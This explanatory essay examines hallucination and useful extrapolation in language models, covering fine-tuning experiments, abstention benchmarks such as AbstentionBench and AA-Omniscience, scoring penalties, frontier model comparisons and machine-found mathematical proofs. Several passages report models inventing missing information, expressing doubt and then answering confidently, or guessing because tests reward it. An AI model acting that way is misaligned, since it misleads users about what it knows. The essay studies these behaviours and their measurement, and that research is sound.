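A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, but it can infer many other new statements. For example, if Alice lives in Paris, she probably speaks French. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the process behind such inferences also produces false ones. In this process, which they call out-of-context reasoning, a model combines pieces of knowledge from its training to reach a conclusion that wasn't in the training data.

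The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. One dataset included the city each person lived in, but included the language they spoke for only 20% of the people. The test asked about the languages of the other 80%. Other datasets paired facts with no causal connection, such as a person's country and preferred programming language. Another dataset scrambled the real pairs of cities and languages, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese.

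The table gives the average rank of the answer that fits the training pattern, where 0 means the model ranked it the most likely of ten candidates. In all but the first column, a low number means the model extended an accidental or false pattern to new people.

| Model | City and language | City and scrambled language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
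| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Every model extended the real link almost perfectly. The evidence for the invented links is more mixed. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a color would rank the five colors at random and average 2. Of the 20 results for invented links, 17 are better than 2, but only 10 are below 1. Examples of as few as four people per pattern were sometimes enough.

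Huang and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind most language models. They prove that training favors weights built from a few shared patterns over weights that store each person separately. A shared pattern can be a sensible rule, such as "people in Paris speak French", or an unfounded one, such as "people in this country code in Java". A learning-theory guarantee for neural networks would need to describe this kind of preference among rules, though the proof covers only this small model. This preference may also help explain why fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it invent others.

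If right and wrong inferences have the same source, suppressing it would remove both. But a model also has knowledge from before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples support the Java rule as strongly as the French one, while general knowledge about countries and programming favors only the French one. The models already inferred real links more reliably than invented ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to knowledge from earlier training. A method that used this knowledge to decide when to abstain might keep most of the right inferences. The experiment included no abstention training, so it doesn't show how many right inferences would be lost.

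### Does reducing errors reduce creativity?

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative as well. They tested three methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

- **Chain of Verification** has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and then revise.
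- **DoLa** contrasts the predictions of a late layer of the network with those of an earlier one, which favors words that the network settles on late.
- **Retrieval** adds relevant documents to the prompt.

They measured convergent creativity, which means solving a problem correctly within its constraints, and divergent creativity, which means producing varied or unusual ideas. The tasks were programming problems with a growing list of forbidden techniques, and stories that had to satisfy up to 39 requirements. The table shows approximate changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

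| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Mostly +2% to +12.5%; Mistral −3% to +2% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method, and reducing hallucination has no single effect on creativity. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification's checking questions lead a model to consider more alternatives, though they did not test which part of the method produced its gains. They suggest that DoLa suppresses early layers that matter for creative output, and they found that activity in early layers best predicted divergent output. Strengthening the layers most closely linked to creativity and weakening the least linked ones raised divergent creativity without lowering convergent creativity. They also suspect that the retrieved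 documents were often irrelevant.

These scores are a weak measure of useful extrapolation. The divergent score for programs is the share of a solution's techniques that don't appear in about 30 human solutions, and a program that doesn't work can still score highly. The score for stories rewards varied sequences of words, so random words would score well. Banerjee and colleagues describe both tasks as only a proxy for forming scientific hypotheses.

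The convergent score for programs comes closer, because a solution must pass every test while avoiding techniques that the problem forbids. The score barely changed, which suggests that these methods lose few right answers on such problems. The evidence is limited because none of the methods teaches a model to abstain, and the paper doesn't report how many errors each one prevented. A more direct test would use problems unlike those in training and count both the correct solutions lost and the wrong ones avoided.

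## Frontier models on factual questions and open problems, 2025–2026

Most of the language models in the training experiments had between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, so they have fewer to decline, and they might also be better at identifying which ones to decline. The leading models of 2026 can answer far more questions correctly than their predecessors. But when some of the most accurate ones failed to answer a factual question correctly, they gave a wrong answer at least half the time instead of abstaining. The most cautious models got fewer questions right.

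### Size made no difference in 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers made more unanswerable questions from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

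Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined about the same share of unanswerable questions on average. More knowledge doesn't help with a question about a particular dog's weight, because no training text contains the answer, and the model has to detect that it is missing. A small language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Its errors could hide a small effect of model size, but probably not a large benefit from fifty times as many parameters.

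Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason longer raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further. Reinforcement learning has the same effect in smaller models, where it is called the "hallucination tax".

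Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training, which helps identify the cause. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, reduced abstention. In these experiments, training for ability reduced caution, the reverse of most of the conflicts described so far.

The conflict also depended on the kind of question. More accurate models tended to abstain more on mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention without retraining, so the models could detect some unanswerable questions that they normally answered. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

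### How scoreboards reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. They illustrate this with figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. The figures compare two small models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
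| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost just 0.05, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher. If each error lost 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. Declining every question would score 0, so even the more cautious model answered too many questions for that penalty.

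Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't change the incentive to guess while hundreds of established tests still reward it. They therefore want the established tests to include stated penalties for errors. A test with several stated penalties could also show whether a model adjusts its behavior to them. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests that many models would adjust too little without further training.

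"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that small models can avoid hallucination too. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Learning more can therefore create borderline cases as well as remove them.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It sets the error penalty λ at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly.

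The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. In October 2026, the leading models had net scores of around 50 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). The revision lowered most scores slightly, so easier questions don't explain the improvement since 2025.

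The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It therefore differs from selective risk, which ignores declined questions. Suppose one model gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45. Both have a hallucination rate of 50%, but the first is right on 95% of the questions it answers and the second on 18%.

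A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%.

### Four leading models in autumn 2026

The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. The share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, and coverage is the sum of the shares of right and wrong answers. This slightly understates coverage because it leaves out partly right answers.

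| Model and effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | At least 68% | 59% | At most 19% | At least 87% | At least 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 50% | 17% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Opus's accuracy of 65.3% is derived from its net score (65.3 − 0.5 × 34.7 is about 48). Artificial Analysis gives only a rank for GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Claude Fable 5.2. The limits in the table therefore assume that its accuracy is at least 68%, which is the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in October.

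Which model is best depends on the penalty for errors, which would be higher for a hospital than for a quiz team. Among the three models with exact figures, Opus scores highest if the penalty is below about 0.6 points per error, Carbon if it is between 0.6 and roughly 4, and Argon if it is higher. At a penalty of 9, Argon would score about 29 points per 100 questions, Carbon 16 and Opus −90.

The different effort settings probably matter little here. Opus was right on 66% of questions at its second-highest setting and about 65% at its highest. On the first version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at both settings above that. Across all the firm's tests, by contrast, Opus's overall score rose from 35 at low effort to 58 at maximum effort.

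*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes that rate to a November 7 update of version 1.1, but the rate is most likely Argon's, and 11% is the better figure for Carbon. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% and Argon at 4% on that version. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which fits Argon. Carbon's accuracy is 58%, so a 4.2% rate would give it a net score of about 56, but Artificial Analysis reports 54.

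### Caution at the top of the rankings

In late October, Carbon led the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work. It scored highest on four, including one of very hard academic questions and one of scientific research tasks. A model can therefore decline more than a third of factual questions and still be among the best at difficult, unfamiliar work.

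Carbon's caution also helped it reach first place. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of the index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on 100% minus the hallucination rate. Carbon earned about 5.8 points for accuracy and 4.5 for its low hallucination rate, while Opus earned about 6.5 and 2.5. This test therefore put Carbon about 1.3 points ahead of Opus, and its lead in the whole index was only 1 point, 59 to 58. If the firm had counted only accuracy on this test, Opus would probably have been first.

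This is a small version of the reform that Kalai and colleagues want. Suppose Opus began to decline 10 more questions in every 100, and had been answering half of those correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 65% to 60% and its hallucination rate from 50% to about 31%, while its index score would rise by about 0.4 points. A ranking based only on accuracy would penalize this change.

The incentive to abstain is still weak, because in the rest of the index a failed attempt generally scores no worse than no attempt. One test has AI agents carry out tasks in simulated business software, with rules against actions such as changing a record that should stay as it is. An agent scores 0 on a task if it breaks a rule or does nothing. Three weeks after Carbon took the lead, GPT-6.2 Astra overtook it with a hallucination rate of 59%.

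### What different models can't show

Carbon gave 7 fewer right answers than Opus and made 13 fewer errors, but caution may not be the reason it gave fewer right answers. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, training text and much else. Carbon may know fewer facts than Opus, or it may know just as many and withhold some.

Successive models from one company make a somewhat better comparison. The next table gives results per 100 questions for three Gemini models on the first version of AA-Omniscience. It combines accuracy figures from Artificial Analysis with a report in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the hallucination rate fell 38 percentage points, from 88%, between the first two models. The figures for Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

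| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 38.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |

Per 100 questions, the first step avoided 16 errors and lost 1 right answer, and the second avoided 15 errors and lost 5 right answers. A single model with a rising threshold for answering would show the same pattern, but these are three different models. Argon scored 53 on the overall index of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, so Argon may well store more facts than its predecessor. If it does, it abstains on more than 5 questions per 100 that it could have answered correctly. If it stores fewer, it could not have given some of the missing answers even if it had tried.

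The step from Argon to Carbon is just as ambiguous. On version 1.1, Carbon gave 10 more right answers per 100 questions and between 2 and 3 more wrong ones. Google may have given Carbon more factual knowledge, or made it readier to answer. Making Argon answer every question would help separate these explanations. If it then got 58% right, it already had enough knowledge to match Carbon's accuracy.

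Changes to the questions can also look like changes in a model. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the first version of the test to 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may explain part of Argon's drop, because right answers wrongly marked as errors can make up much of the total for a model that makes few real errors. This explanation is incomplete, since correcting the same questions should have lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate as well.

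The companies' own figures are hard to compare with these. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% later the same day, and the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of the performance users would get. Both Astra figures are far below the 50% that Artificial Analysis measured, but they need not conflict with it. A model that gets 96 of 100 easier questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 2 has an error rate of 2% across all the questions, but a hallucination rate of 50% by the AA-Omniscience formula.

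The GPT-5 system card is more useful because its SimpleQA results separate right answers, errors and abstentions. o4-mini declined only 1% of questions, so its 24% accuracy is close to what it would score if it had to answer every question. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but declined more than half the questions, so 22% is a lower limit on what it would score under the same condition. If it could have answered a tenth of the declined questions correctly, it would have got about 5 more right per 100 questions asked.

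To measure the effect of abstention training, a laboratory would need to train two copies of the same model, one with a reward for abstaining and one without, and compare their accuracy when they must answer every question. He et al. made a similar comparison with a 30-billion-parameter model and found almost no difference. A frontier laboratory could repeat it at full scale. Until one does, readers can use the public figures to rank these models for a given penalty, but not to tell whether a model withheld an answer or lost the ability to give it.

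### Open problems and proof checkers

Current models are better at working out answers than at recalling them. On HLE-Diamond, the set of hard academic questions that Carbon led, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50%, respectively, of the knowledge questions. One reason, given by the missing-mass bound, is that reasoning cannot recover an arbitrary fact that is absent from the training text. The answer to an open mathematical problem is also absent, but it follows from known rules.

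AI systems resolved dozens of such problems in 2026. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November while working with internal Claude models. These proofs are the strongest form of useful extrapolation, because nobody had found the answers before.

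The attempts often fail. In its largest release, in October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so most required a general proof.

The overall success rate was about 9%. If the model had written a confident proof for every problem and nobody could tell the good ones from the bad, readers would have faced almost ten false proofs for each real result. The collection would have had a negative value if each false proof lost more than about 0.1 points. Under Chow's rule, with an ordinary penalty of 1, the model would have attempted only problems it had at least an even chance of solving. Unless it could identify those problems in advance,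 it would have attempted very few.

A proof checker changes the calculation. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes out every step of a proof so precisely that a computer can verify it. An attempt that fails the check never reaches the reader as a false result, so its main cost is computing time. If a solution is worth v, an attempt costs c, and the chance of success is p, the expected gain from trying is

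p × v − c.

An attempt is worthwhile when its probability of success exceeds its cost divided by the value of a solution. For a solution worth $100,000 and an attempt that costs $1,000, the threshold is 1%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each published result took between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, including the failures. Training the model to decline hard problems would have saved some of that money, at the risk of losing proofs that nobody else had found.

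The system also doesn't need to withhold right answers, because the checker either passes or fails a complete formal proof. It can attempt every problem, then abstain on exactly the attempts that failed. This achieves in practice the perfect ordering that Rabanser and Papernot use as an ideal.

Lean can check only proofs that someone has fully formalized. Of the 372 results, 42%, or about 156, came with a complete Lean certificate. If OpenAI had published only those, it would have withheld about 216 others. By October 10 the company had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 more, so publishing only certified proofs would have withheld at least 70 sound or repairable results for each one withdrawn. Errors in uncertified proofs take more work to find, because mathematicians have to read the proofs. People must also confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, since a checker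 can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Some tasks, such as writing software, fall between recalling a birthday and proving a theorem. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis made a similar distinction, arguing that a model should never make up facts but that attempts which may fail are useful in writing software. Tests catch many but not all faults in a program, so some risk remains when a model attempts code it may get wrong. Checking a factual answer requires an outside source, and is easy if a reliable document states the answer.

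One assistant often handles all of these requests, so a fixed level of caution will suit some of them badly. A model trained to abstain under a high penalty may also stop searching too soon, as Mohamadi and colleagues saw on logic puzzles. That habit would be especially harmful on problems where a checker could have caught the mistakes. A penalty stated in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, could also be used outside tests. The user or developer would set it high for a question about a drug dose and close to zero for a proof that a computer will check.
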